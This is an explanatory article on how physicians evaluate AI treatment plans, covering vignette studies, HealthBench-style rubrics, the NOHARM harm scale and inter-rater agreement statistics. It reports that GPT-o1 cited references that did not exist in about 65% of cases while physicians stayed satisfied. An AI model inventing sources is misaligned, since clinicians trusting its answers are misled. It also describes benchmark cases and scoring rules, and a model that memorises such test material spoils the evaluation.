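# Physician validation of AI treatment recommendations: collecting clinicians' judgements, comparing model plans with medical notes, and how doctors respond to AI advice

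## What does it mean to have physicians validate an AI treatment recommendation?

Physician validation of AI treatment recommendations means using doctors' judgement to decide whether to trust an AI system's advice on treating patients. The advice may be a single drug dose or a whole plan covering drugs, doses, tests, referrals, follow-up and what to tell the patient. Developers ask physicians to rate such plans before a system goes into use. Researchers compare the plans with what physicians wrote in patients' records. Clinics that adopt a system usually have a physician make the final decision. The term "validation" covers all three checks, although a system that does well on one can do badly on another.

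### A patient with a suspected thyroid disorder

A Google Research study includes most of the elements of physician validation. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) gave nine primary care physicians a set of vignettes, which are written cases that stand in for live patients. Each physician wrote a plan, then saw an AI plan for the same patient and could revise their own.

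One vignette describes a 45-year-old librarian who has had four months of exhaustion and memory lapses. She feels the cold, has gained 6 kg in three months and worries about early dementia. Her pulse is slow, at 56 beats a minute, and her thyroid gland is firm and enlarged. No blood results are available yet. These findings suggest hypothyroidism, a shortage of thyroid hormone, which doctors treat with levothyroxine, a replacement hormone, often for life.

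The physician ordered a heart tracing, an ultrasound and blood tests including thyroid-stimulating hormone (TSH), thyroid antibodies and cortisol, and meant to start levothyroxine once the results were in. The AI plan, from Google's Gemini 3 Flash model, usefully added a separate measurement of free T4 (the thyroid hormone itself), a cholesterol test, and formal tests of memory and mood. It also called for starting a full dose of levothyroxine that same day.

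The researchers scored the two plans using BMJ Best Practice, an online reference work for clinicians, as the reference standard. For this patient, it recommends measuring TSH and free T4 and prescribing only after the results confirm the shortage. The scores came from an automated grader, a language model that replaces physician raters once its developers have checked its scores against physicians' own. It rated both plans a "minor deviation", defined as suboptimal but safe, because the physician's plan didn't list free T4 and the AI's plan prescribed too early. The physician then adopted the free T4, cholesterol, memory and mood tests but rejected the prescription, saying "I would only start levothyroxine if the levels are low", and the revised plan received the top grade.

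Calling the AI plan "safe" is debatable, because levothyroxine can trigger an adrenal crisis in a patient whose adrenal glands are failing. That is presumably why the physician wanted a cortisol level first, and a stricter judge might have rated the AI plan even lower.

### Why treatment is harder to check than diagnosis

Later evidence can often settle whether a diagnosis was right. A laboratory test could show within days whether the librarian was short of thyroid hormone, but it couldn't show whether starting the drug a week earlier would have helped or hurt her, because she can live through only one of the two plans. Her outcome under that plan is also weak evidence of whether it was a good one, since patients sometimes recover under poor plans and get worse under good ones.

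More than one plan may also be acceptable. The grading scale that Bergamaschi and colleagues used gives full marks to a sound alternative, such as an equivalent drug from the same class. Guidelines sometimes differ between countries, so an AI plan that is right in one can be wrong in another. One of the study's test cases is a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. The US edition of BMJ Best Practice recommends that she start a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The international edition does not, because it follows British guidance, which offers statins routinely from a risk of 10%.

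For some conditions, experts have not agreed on the best treatment even within one country. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat sepsis in different ways and still debate how to balance intravenous fluids against vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure, though practice has been moving from fluids towards vasopressors. A physician's rating of a sepsis plan therefore partly reflects their position in that debate.

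Physicians also have to judge whether a plan suits the particular patient and setting. A patient may not want another daily tablet or may be unable to pay for it, and a rural clinic may have no scanner. Bergamaschi and colleagues concede that, for such reasons, adherence to a guideline is an imperfect measure of quality, particularly in older patients with several illnesses at once. They also point out that a language model has no incentive to limit the tests and referrals it lists, whereas a physician has to ration both and often spreads tests over several visits. A scoring scheme that penalises omissions more than extras will therefore favour the model.

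Success at diagnosis is a poor predictor of success at treatment. In the same study, the strongest Gemini models approached or exceeded 90% adherence when listing possible diagnoses. They did worse on treatment, where their plans more often left out a therapy specific to the patient's circumstances, a safety check before starting a drug, or the next step if the first failed.

### The physician as judge, author and reviewer

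Before a system goes into use, physicians judge it by rating its plans for a set of test cases, usually against written criteria and with no patient waiting. Raters who neither treated the patients nor took part in the experiment form an expert panel. The ratings assess the model and can also serve as the standard for checking an automated grader, as physicians' ratings of AI plans for 200 vignettes did in the Google study.

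A physician can also take part without knowing it. Researchers take a note in which the physician recorded the treatment they chose for a patient, give a model the same patient's details, and measure how closely its plan matches the recorded one. Nobody has asked the physician for an opinion of the model. The physician wrote the note to care for that patient, and researchers only later used it as an answer key.

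A physician validates an AI treatment recommendation by reviewing it for a patient in their care and accepting, changing or rejecting it. The physician can use information that the software lacks. Habli and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends more fluid, because the electronic record does not capture every loss, for a patient whom the clinician can see is already waterlogged. They also point out that the system adds little if the physician takes the time to form an independent opinion, but the review adds little if the physician accepts the advice blindly.

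The librarian's physician avoided the dilemma by accepting some of the AI's items and rejecting one. But the experiment required the physician to write a complete plan before seeing the AI's, so the physician had already formed an independent opinion. A busy clinic has no such rule unless someone imposes it. For the same reason, a panel's high rating of a model is weak evidence that reviewers will catch its occasional bad plan, and a high acceptance rate may reflect reviewers' workload as much as the quality of the advice.

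### Three kinds of system

The oldest systems covered here recommend doses and learn from hospital records. They treat an intensive care record as a series of measurements and doses that ends in survival or death. They use reinforcement learning, a method in which software learns from rewards and penalties which actions lead to better results over time, to estimate which dose tends to lead to survival for a patient in a given condition. One example is the AI Clinician, which Imperial College London built to recommend fluids and vasopressors in sepsis. These systems output only a dose or a range of doses, which a physician can compare with the dose actually given. The recommendation usually comes without a reason that a physician could examine.

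Language models that write whole treatment plans work from a plain-language description of the patient. Some, including the one that wrote the librarian's plan, first search the web or a medical library. Plans from language models are harder to judge as a whole, because a page may contain ten good recommendations and one bad one, and a single overall rating doesn't show which is which.

A note checker reads a clinician's note as the clinician types, compares the entries with one another and with accepted practice, and raises an alert when something seems missing or wrong. Primary care clinics in Kenya have used one. It does not propose a plan at the outset, and the clinician has already formed a view by the time an alert appears, which eases the reviewer's dilemma. However, a clinician may take the absence of an alert for approval.

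### What a medical note contains

A medical note is the written record of one encounter with a patient. Many physicians divide it into four sections, abbreviated as SOAP. "Subjective" holds what the patient reports, such as the librarian's exhaustion and memory lapses. "Objective" holds findings and measurements, such as the pulse of 56 and the enlarged thyroid. "Assessment" is the physician's opinion of what is wrong, and "plan" is what the physician intends to do about it. Physicians often combine the last two into an "assessment and plan", a list of problems with a line or two of action under each. Researchers compare a model's plan with this part of the note.

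A medical note is usually short. Physicians write notes for colleagues and themselves, and Bergamaschi and colleagues observe that these notes record priorities rather than a full account. The librarian's physician received a lower grade because of this. The plan included TSH and "thyroid studies", which many colleagues would take to cover free T4, but the grader counted free T4 as missing because the physician had not listed it separately. Notes also tend to omit options the physician considered and dropped, and the patient's reasons for declining something.

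In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 30% of respondents reported using AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. This is a further, recent complication because some of the notes that researchers will treat as the human standard already contain AI-generated wording, and perhaps AI suggestions.

### Concordance, appropriateness, uptake and override

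Concordance is the degree to which a model's plan matches what a physician wrote or did, and it does not imply that either is right. Appropriateness is a judgement that a plan's expected benefit outweighs its harm for the patient, whether or not the plan matches the note. Physicians have long used the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method to rate treatments on that basis.

A model's plan can be concordant with a physician's note and still be inappropriate. Suppose a 57-year-old man has mildly raised blood pressure and a ten-year cardiovascular risk a little above 8%. Until 2025, American guidance recommended drugs for patients like him only if their risk was at least 10%, so a physician who wrote "diet and exercise" in 2024 was following it. The 2025 guideline lowered the threshold to 7.5%. A model that recommends diet and exercise alone today would match the 2024 note but omit a drug that current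 guidance recommends.

The reverse happened in the Google study. A 45-year-old man had coughed for a month, with streaks of blood, drenching night sweats and weight loss, and antibiotics had not helped. The physician's first plan was a chest CT scan, a broad set of blood tests and a return visit in a week. The AI plan treated tuberculosis as the likely cause and included a chest X-ray, sputum tests, wearing a mask and avoiding public transport, which the man used daily. The AI plan was discordant with the physician's on nearly every point, but it was appropriate according to BMJ Best Practice and the physician's was not. The physician changed course after reading it.

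Uptake is the extent to which a clinician follows AI advice, whether in full, in part or not at all. An override is a clinician's decision to reject advice or an alert after seeing it. The librarian's physician showed partial uptake, overriding the advice on levothyroxine. Neither term implies that the clinician decided well or badly. If the other physician had refused the sputum tests, that dangerous decision would also have been an override.

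### How widely physicians use AI for treatment questions

The largest count of clinicians' AI use covers OpenEvidence, a free platform that answers clinicians' questions from medical literature and sells advertising to drug and device companies. In October 2026, *JAMA* published an analysis of its use by about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Clinical decisions, mainly about treatment and management, made up 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis 13.9%. Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) reports that the study included 556,200 physicians and about 271 million questions in total, or about 285 per clinician over two and a half years.

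*OpenEvidence* (2026), an article on the French-language site iamedicale, reports that treatment alone accounted for 33.1% of physicians' questions. It also notes that most published evaluations of such tools concern diagnosis and exam questions, so the most common use is also one of the least tested. Clinicians also often asked about fields other than their own, where they have the least knowledge to catch an error. The share of such questions ranged from 35% in the lowest specialty to 88% in emergency medicine, according to Nonalgorithmic. The study measured only use, not whether the answers were right or what happened to the patients, and three of its authors work for OpenEvidence.

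Surveys give lower and vaguer figures. The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 but did not ask about treatment advice, so it has no figure to compare with a headline such as Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026). The closest use it listed was summarizing medical research and standards of care, which 39% used AI for, up from 13% in 2024. The survey's best-known figure, 81%, counts "any awareness or use" of AI and includes 9% who were unsure which tools their practice offered. The other 72% reported at least one use, often for paperwork.

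The American pattern may not hold elsewhere. In the qualitative study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, general practice trainees in Germany used AI mostly to explore possible diagnoses, though they also used it to check doses, find alternative treatments and compare drugs.

In the Association's survey of American physicians, 88% said that having a trusted entity validate and keep monitoring an AI tool's safety and efficacy was important to their adopting it.

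## How are physicians' assessments of a model's plan collected?

Researchers can ask physicians what they think of an AI plan or record what physicians change in it. The questions range from one overall grade for the plan to a separate rating for every action a doctor might take. The same plan can score well by one method and look dangerous by another.

### Grading a single plan

The simplest method is to show a physician a case and a plan and ask for a grade on an ordinal scale, whose points have an order but no fixed distance between them. Some scales record the physician's impression. In *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues, 2026), physicians marked from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that an answer was reliable, relevant, clear and so on. Other scales tie each grade to a clinical consequence. Bergamaschi and colleagues used a four-point scale on which 3 means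 a minor deviation, 2 means a clinically significant flaw without immediate risk of severe harm, and 1 means a contraindicated treatment, an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition. The physician's first plan for the librarian and the AI's plan each got 3.

An impression scale measures satisfaction, and a fluent plan can satisfy physicians whatever its content. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found that satisfaction was barely related to the quality of the literature an answer cited. About 65% of the references from GPT-o1, an OpenAI model, did not exist, yet physicians were no less satisfied with its answers.

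Defining each grade leaves less room for personal preference, but raters still have to reduce a page of recommendations to one number, and they do this differently. Ten rheumatologists graded model answers for *Large language models show high clinical safety but differences in completeness* (2026), which acknowledges that the grades depended on each rater's clinical experience and interpretation of the guidelines.

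### Comparing answers side by side

In a side-by-side comparison, researchers remove the authors' names from two or more answers to the same question, and the physician picks the better one or ranks them all. The physician doesn't have to decide what a 3 or a 4 means, as on a rating scale. *Assessment of Physician Preferences for Large Language Model–Generated Responses* (Brooks and colleagues, 2026) used this method with patients' questions from AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified physicians reply. Physicians ranked the forum reply against answers from two AI models, and they placed GPT-4.0's answer above the forum physician's in 118 of 150 pairings.

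Such a result is only relative, since the preferred answer may still be unsafe and any model looks good when compared with weak answers. The forum physicians were writing to strangers, probably in their spare time, so their replies are a poor guide to how they would treat their own clinic patients. Clues to the source also remain after the names are removed, because language models tend to write longer answers with more headings than busy doctors do.

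### Writing a rubric for each case

A rubric splits the judgement into many small ones. Physicians write a list of criteria for a particular case, and a grader decides whether an answer meets each one. The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026).

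Each HealthBench criterion carries points, positive for something a good answer contains and negative for an error or a risk. An automated grader, a kind of tool that a later section examines, checks the answer against every criterion. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, set out the scoring rule:

case score = (points for all criteria met, including negative points) ÷ (total positive points available)

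The model's overall score is the average across cases, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1.

*HealthBench Professional* (2026) applies the same idea to questions from clinicians, covering advice on patient care, writing and documentation, and medical research. For each of its 525 conversations, three or more physicians wrote and adjudicated the rubric over three phases. *InclusionMed* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, notes that the official score is adjusted for length because longer answers can do better with automated graders.

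OpenAI made the test hard on purpose. About a third of the conversations come from physicians trying to expose weaknesses in its models, and the hardest conversations appear 3.5 times as often as they otherwise would, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. A version of GPT-5.4 set up for clinicians scored 59.0, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and web access. Because the cases were chosen this way, neither score measures how often the model or the physicians would be right in ordinary practice.

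A rubric measures how many of its authors' criteria an answer meets, which favours exhaustive answers. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians at top-tier Chinese hospitals to answer 285 cases, and a second group of physicians marked the answers against 30 criteria per case. The average answer met about 10 of the 30. The physicians wrote shorter answers than a high score requires, so their low scores are weak evidence that they manage patients badly.

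Rubric authors also can't list every mistake in advance. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) inserted errors into answers to 500 HealthBench questions and found that the existing criteria could miss clinically meaningful ones. Criteria written for one country may also misjudge answers written for another. When Hisada and colleagues adapted 79 HealthBench conversations to Japanese drugs, guidelines and emergency numbers, the verdict changed on 17.7% of the criteria they had modified, compared with 7.3% when they simply graded the same answers again.

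Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, traced about 86% of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Large studies, however, find that physicians follow guidelines in only about 55% to 60% of their care. Some of that gap is poor care and some is sensible adjustment to the patient, but physicians writing criteria at a desk seem to apply a different standard from the one they apply in the clinic.

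### Rating every option before any plan exists

An expert panel can also rate individual actions instead of whole plans. Researchers list everything a doctor might plausibly do for a patient, and the panel rates each item. The ratings then serve as the reference standard for any number of plans, whether a model or a physician wrote them. The raters never see a finished plan, so its fluency and authorship can't sway them. A 2026 experiment on sepsis treatment, covered in a later section, also relied on an expert panel.

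The usual scale comes from the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method. Raters score each action from 1 to 9 without considering cost. Scores of 1 to 3 mean inappropriate, 4 to 6 uncertain and 7 to 9 appropriate.

A harm scale grades how badly a patient could suffer. The World Health Organization's International Classification for Patient Safety sorts harm into tiers such as mild, moderate and severe. Safety teams use such tiers for incidents that have already happened. Raters assessing a model's plan have to estimate the harm it could cause, so their ratings are less certain.

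Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) combined the two scales in *First, do NOHARM*, a study they have since expanded. They chose 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist for advice about a patient. They altered the details to protect patients' identities. Eight language models listed good and bad options for every case, 17,278 in all, and a physician merged the duplicates, leaving 4,249. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option without seeing one another's ratings. The full panel of 29 physicians produced 12,747 ratings.

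The further an action's score is from the middle of the scale, the more severe the error. Leaving out an action with a score of 9 is a severe error of omission, and recommending one with a score of 1 is a severe error of commission. Scores of 8 and 2 make the error moderate, and 7 and 3 make it mild. An error counts as severe only if all three raters called it severe. In the summary score, mild, moderate and severe errors have weights of 1, 8 and 24.

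The models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Doing nothing would have had that potential in 37% of cases. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Clinical tools that search medical sources before answering had the lowest error rates.

These percentages describe what could happen if a physician followed the advice exactly and added nothing, so they do not estimate how many patients would be harmed. Wu and colleagues also acknowledge that their automated grader was strict. It often scored an action as missing when the plan only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up. Because AI models drafted the list of options, a good or dangerous action that none of the eight models listed could go unrated.

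The same ratings allowed a fair comparison between models and physicians. In a randomised crossover study, 101 American generalists each wrote plans for six cases: two with conventional resources and no AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Their plans scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than those of the leading models working alone. Physicians who used the assistant exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case and left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. If they had adopted all of its suggestions, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the assistant's.

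### One plan, three verdicts

An invented case shows how much the methods' results can differ. A 74-year-old woman has a bladder infection. She takes spironolactone for heart failure, and the drug raises blood potassium. A model recommends a urine culture, three days of the common antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a list of symptoms that mean she should return, and a phone call after two days. Trimethoprim also raises potassium, and the two drugs together can cause a fatal heart rhythm.

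A physician reading quickly gives the plan 4 out of 5 for quality. The plan is clear and brief, and it recommends a standard antibiotic at a standard dose.

A second physician scores the plan against this rubric:

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Orders a urine culture | +5 | Yes |
| Names a standard antibiotic, with dose and duration | +7 | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that should bring her back | +5 | Yes |
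| Arranges follow-up | +3 | Yes |
| Checks potassium and kidney function | +4 | No |
| Prescribes trimethoprim to a patient on spironolactone | −8 | Yes |

The plan earns 20 points and loses 8, so it scores 12 out of a possible 24, or 50%, which looks mediocre but hardly alarming. If the rubric's writers had not foreseen the drug interaction, they would have left out the last line and the plan would have scored 83%.

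A panel using the NOHARM scale gave "start trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole" three ratings of 1 for this patient. The plan therefore contains a severe error of commission, which the culture and the phone call do not cancel. If one rater had given a 2, the unanimity rule would have lowered the error to moderate.

Real models show the same pattern. In *NPCBench* (2026), a test on cancer of the nasopharynx (the upper part of the throat), GPT-5.1 had the highest rubric score, 58.4. The automated grader found major errors in 14.6% of GPT-5.1's responses, though this figure is rough because the grader agreed with physicians on only about 70% of criteria. A developer could reasonably use the rubric score to compare two versions of a model, but a clinic deciding whether to act on a plan needs to know about the worst item in it.

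### Recording what physicians change

Bergamaschi and colleagues used a before-and-after design, which measures the AI's influence by comparing a physician's first plan with the revised one. Across 200 vignettes, the share of plans that fully met the guideline standard rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. The grade went up for 25.5% of plans and down for 3.0%.

Some of that gain may have come from physicians looking at the case twice, because no comparison group revised its plans without AI. Physicians may also defend a plan they have just written, which would shrink the measured effect. The crossover design of Wu and colleagues avoids both problems by giving each physician different cases with and without AI, but it doesn't record what the physician would have done for the same patient unaided.

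In a working clinic, software can log whether clinicians accept, edit or override each suggestion. This takes little effort and captures real decisions, but it measures only uptake. Unless clinicians record their reasons, researchers can't tell from the log whether a suggestion was overridden because it was bad or because the patient refused the drug. They also can't tell what clinicians would have done without the advice, which is one reason to run a system in shadow mode first, with its suggestions hidden from clinicians.

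A log can be used to measure physicians' corrections only if it keeps the model's original output. Suppose a model proposes 10 mg of a drug, the physician corrects the dose to 5 mg, and the software saves only the final version. An auditor will see an AI-assisted plan with the right dose and may credit the model with it.

In a small study of diagnosis, *Modeling Expert–AI Diagnostic Alignment via Immutable Inference Snapshots*, Panagoulias, Tsichrintzi and colleagues (2026) had a model examine 21 photographs of skin conditions and write a report for each with a main diagnosis and some alternatives. They saved an unaltered copy of each report before a physician could confirm, remove or add diagnoses. The main diagnosis stayed the same in 15 cases and changed in the other six. Overwriting the original reports would have erased the record of those six corrections.

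The same study reports 100% "comprehensive concordance", but this figure deserves little weight because a case counts as concordant if the two reports share even one diagnosis, and the physician had started from the model's list. Only one physician reviewed each case, and the paper gives two different figures, 23.8% and 36.8%, for how often physicians reordered the diagnoses.

Saved drafts can also show where human review was weakest. Hisada and colleagues kept every version of their Japanese rubrics. Independent reviewers raised concerns about 5.0% of the criteria where specialists had adopted the AI draft, and 14.1% of the criteria where specialists had kept the plain machine translation.

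### Choices that change the result

**Blinding.** Raters who know that an answer came from an AI may score it lower out of distrust or higher out of enthusiasm. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (2024) reviewed 142 studies and found that 29% described blinded ratings, 14% described unblinded ones, and 56% did not report whether ratings were blinded.

Ben Shitrit and colleagues tried to measure the effect with five physicians at an Israeli hospital. In the first stage, each physician put five treatment dilemmas from their own practice to GPT-4o, GPT-o1 and OpenEvidence, then rated the answers knowing which model had produced them. In the second stage, each physician submitted five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, all in the same format. Researchers obtained three answers from the same models, and a researcher wrote the fourth without AI.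 The physicians knew that a human had written one of the answers, but not which one.

The 75 unblinded and 75 blinded ratings of AI answers had the same median, 4 out of 5 (p = 0.90). This is weak evidence that blinding makes no difference, because the two sets of ratings also differed in the dilemmas used and in who questioned the model. Physicians might have favoured answers to their own questions but also distrusted AI, and the two effects could have cancelled out. If ratings varied as widely as the study's planners allowed for, the study was also too small to reliably detect a difference much smaller than half a point.

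The comparison within the blinded stage is cleaner because the human and AI answers addressed the same dilemmas. Physicians rated the human answers higher for reliability (p = 0.042), new information (p = 0.034) and clarity (p = 0.010), but not significantly higher overall. Because the form had eight questions, none of those three results would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple testing.

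A rater's judgement of a plan can depend on how much of the chart the rater sees. Kaul and Khurshid describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen ankles. Her diltiazem was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was lowering her potassium. OpenEvidence recommended more furosemide. Her own physician had stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide, and she improved. A rater who saw only "heart failure, swollen ankles" could fairly approve the larger dose, but one who saw her full drug list would have grounds to object.

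Some studies give raters no patient data. *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model*, for example, used questions that had come up at ten European radiotherapy centres, so its raters could judge the answers only as general advice. Wu and colleagues instead added details to their cases so that raters had enough information. They acknowledge that this may have made the cases easier for both models and physicians.

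A rater's specialty can affect which omissions they notice, because a physician who would not have ordered a test is unlikely to mark a plan down for leaving it out. Bergamaschi and colleagues found that primary care physicians working alone met the guideline standard in only 30.2% of specialist cases, so generalists grading AI plans for such cases would probably miss many omissions. Specialists' judgements may also reflect where they work. Most of the NOHARM panel practised at academic medical centres, and a rural clinic may be unable to provide what they consider essential.

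More than four-fifths of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were omissions, which they would have missed if they had scored only harmful recommendations. *IatroBench* (2026) scores harm from omission on a separate scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario on harm reduction, which means making a risky behaviour safer for someone who is going to continue it, GPT-5.2 scored the maximum of 4 while four other models scored 1. Scoring only bad advice would have largely missed this harm.

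### Training models on physicians' feedback

Developers can also use these assessments to train models. In preference training, physicians choose between pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Developers can instead use the points an answer earns on a rubric directly as its reward. OpenAI says that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses and that it turns their feedback into rubrics for measuring its models. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a separate panel of physicians rated answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant model above physician-written ones. It does not say whether OpenAI also uses the rubrics as rewards, so we can't tell from this result how much of the improvement came from physicians' feedback. Training a model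 on a panel's answers can also make them useless for testing it. When Wu and colleagues deliberately trained a small model, MedGemma, on the NOHARM cases they had made public, it scored almost perfectly on those cases but not on the ones they had held back.

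## How far do physicians agree with one another about treatment?

Physicians often disagree about how to treat the same patient, which limits how much can be learned by comparing a model with them. If two physicians would grade a plan differently, its score depends partly on which of them rates it. Measured agreement on treatment questions ranges from little better than chance to almost complete.

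### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two raters give the same answer. It can be high for an uninteresting reason. When one answer is much more common than the other, two raters who ignore the patient will still match most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) ÷ (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater gave each answer as often as they actually did, but assigned the answers at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

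Suppose a physician sees 100 patients with a cough and prescribes an antibiotic to 10 of them. A model that never prescribes agrees with the physician about the other 90, so raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is (0.10 × 0) + (0.90 × 1), which is also 90%, so kappa is 0.

Now suppose a different model prescribes an antibiotic to 10 patients, five of whom also got one from the physician. The model and physician agree on those five and on the 85 patients to whom neither prescribes, so raw agreement is again 90%. Chance agreement is now (0.10 × 0.10) + (0.90 × 0.90), or 82%, and kappa is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or about 0.44. Raw agreement alone would not distinguish this model from the one that never prescribes.

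Kappa can mislead in the other direction when almost all the answers are the same, because a few mismatches then lower it sharply. *Validation of data quality in the Swedish National Register for Breast Cancer* compared register entries with re-extracted data. On whether a multidisciplinary meeting had taken place, the two matched in 95% of cases, yet kappa was zero because the new data contradicted all 17 original records of no meeting. Researchers should therefore report raw agreement and kappa together.

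### Ordered scales and several raters

Cohen's kappa handles two raters and categories with no order. Other designs need other measures:

| Measure | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters use ordered grades, and a near miss should count for more than a wide one |
| Fleiss' kappa | Three or more raters sort cases into categories with no order |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters use any type of scale, and some ratings may be missing |
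| Intraclass correlation | Two or more raters give numerical scores |
| Gwet's AC1 | One answer is so common that kappa becomes misleading |

In *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two oncologists reviewed the scoring of models' answers as correct, partial or incorrect. They agreed on 22 of the 25 items they both saw. On each of the other three, one said "partial" and the other "correct". Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.757. With linear weights, the credit for a pair of grades i and j on a scale of k grades is 1 − |i − j| ÷ (k − 1), so grades one step apart on a three-point scale earn half credit.

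The intraclass correlation compares how much scores vary between plans with how much raters differ over the same plan. Published values often describe the average score of a panel, which is more reliable than any one member's score. In *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026), the values for five expert raters ranged from 0.748, for instructions on taking the medicine, to 0.940, for the Western diagnosis. By the standard conversion, 0.748 for a panel of five corresponds to about 0.37 for a single rater, so a clinic that used the same method with one physician would get much noisier scores.

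### Measured agreement on management

*Oncotype DX results increase concordance in adjuvant chemotherapy recommendations* recorded whether American and Italian oncologists would recommend chemotherapy for patients with early breast cancer. The oncologists gave conflicting recommendations 27% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. The study calls this agreement "moderate", but there are no standard labels for kappa values, and on the scale in *The need for specialist review of pathology in paediatric cancer*, anything below 0.50 is poor.

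Physicians can agree even less when they judge someone else's treatment, as an expert panel does with a model's plan. In *Inter-rater reliability assessment of antibiotic prescription quality*, 13 infectious disease physicians, trainees and pharmacists judged whether evidence supported each prescription in a set. One prescription was approved by a single rater and another by all 13. Kappa was 0.27 overall and 0.35 among the five fully trained physicians.

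Physicians disagree to a similar extent when they judge AI advice. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) gave three internists pairs of answers to real requests for specialist advice, one written by a specialist and one by a model. Although the internists had practised together beforehand, they were unanimous on whether the two answers matched in only 61.3% of cases, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.456. They agreed even less on which of two matching answers they preferred. One chose the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and another 12.5%, and kappa was −0.12. That last figure is based on only 11 cases, but it suggests that a side-by-side comparison with few judges may mostly measure the judges' tastes.

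HealthBench provides the largest set of judgements, though its questions cover all kinds of health topics, not just treatment. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts from 186 physicians on whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, they would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is a little under 0.4. OpenAI's analysis put agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%, apparently on a measure that gives met and unmet criteria equal weight.

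Differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so replacing the harshest or most lenient graders would barely improve agreement. Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but disagreed about borderline ones. A panel can therefore reliably catch a terrible plan but may be unable to tell which of two decent models is better.

Agreement is higher on broad yes-or-no decisions. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three physicians read each of several hundred cases and decided whether the patient should manage at home, whether they should see a clinician, and whether they needed a test, referral or other resource. Kappa among the physicians was 0.67 for managing at home, 0.79 for a visit and 0.73 for resources.

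The study then scored physicians and models against the majority vote of the three physicians. Physicians matched it 90.5% of the time (κ = 0.69) and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 91.7% (κ = 0.72). Always giving the most common answer would already score 84% to 86%. The physicians also had an advantage over the models, because each physician's own vote counted towards the majority. If everyone answered by tossing a coin, each physician would match the majority 75% of the time and a model 50%.

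The physician baseline also needs some caution. The paper reports 92.7% raw agreement among the physicians, which is higher than the rate at which they matched the majority. With three votes per case, physicians can't match the majority less often than they match one another, so the two figures presumably come from different sets of votes.

### Error, missing information and equipoise

Some disagreement comes from error, as when a physician misreads the chart or doesn't know about a drug interaction. Even a good physician can be inconsistent. In a study of diagnosis that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who saw the same biopsies of atypical breast tissue twice repeated their first diagnosis only 53% of the time. Adjudication, in which the raters discuss the case or another physician decides it, is the remedy for error. A study of virtual urgent care, covered in a later section,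 had to break ties between its raters. Adjudication works best when someone can point to the mistake. Otherwise, as Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, the adjudicator's answer is one more opinion, and a different adjudicator might reverse it.

Missing information makes physicians disagree because each fills the gap with a different assumption. In the breast cancer study, conflicting recommendations fell from 27% to 7% and kappa rose from 0.47 to 0.85 after the oncologists saw the result of Oncotype DX, a genomic test that estimates the risk of the cancer returning. Similarly, the raters of antibiotic prescriptions had a kappa of 0.45 when laboratory tests had found a microbe and 0.14 when they had not. The remedy for this kind of disagreement is a fuller chart, because asking more physicians to vote on the same incomplete summary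 would only produce a more precise average of their guesses.

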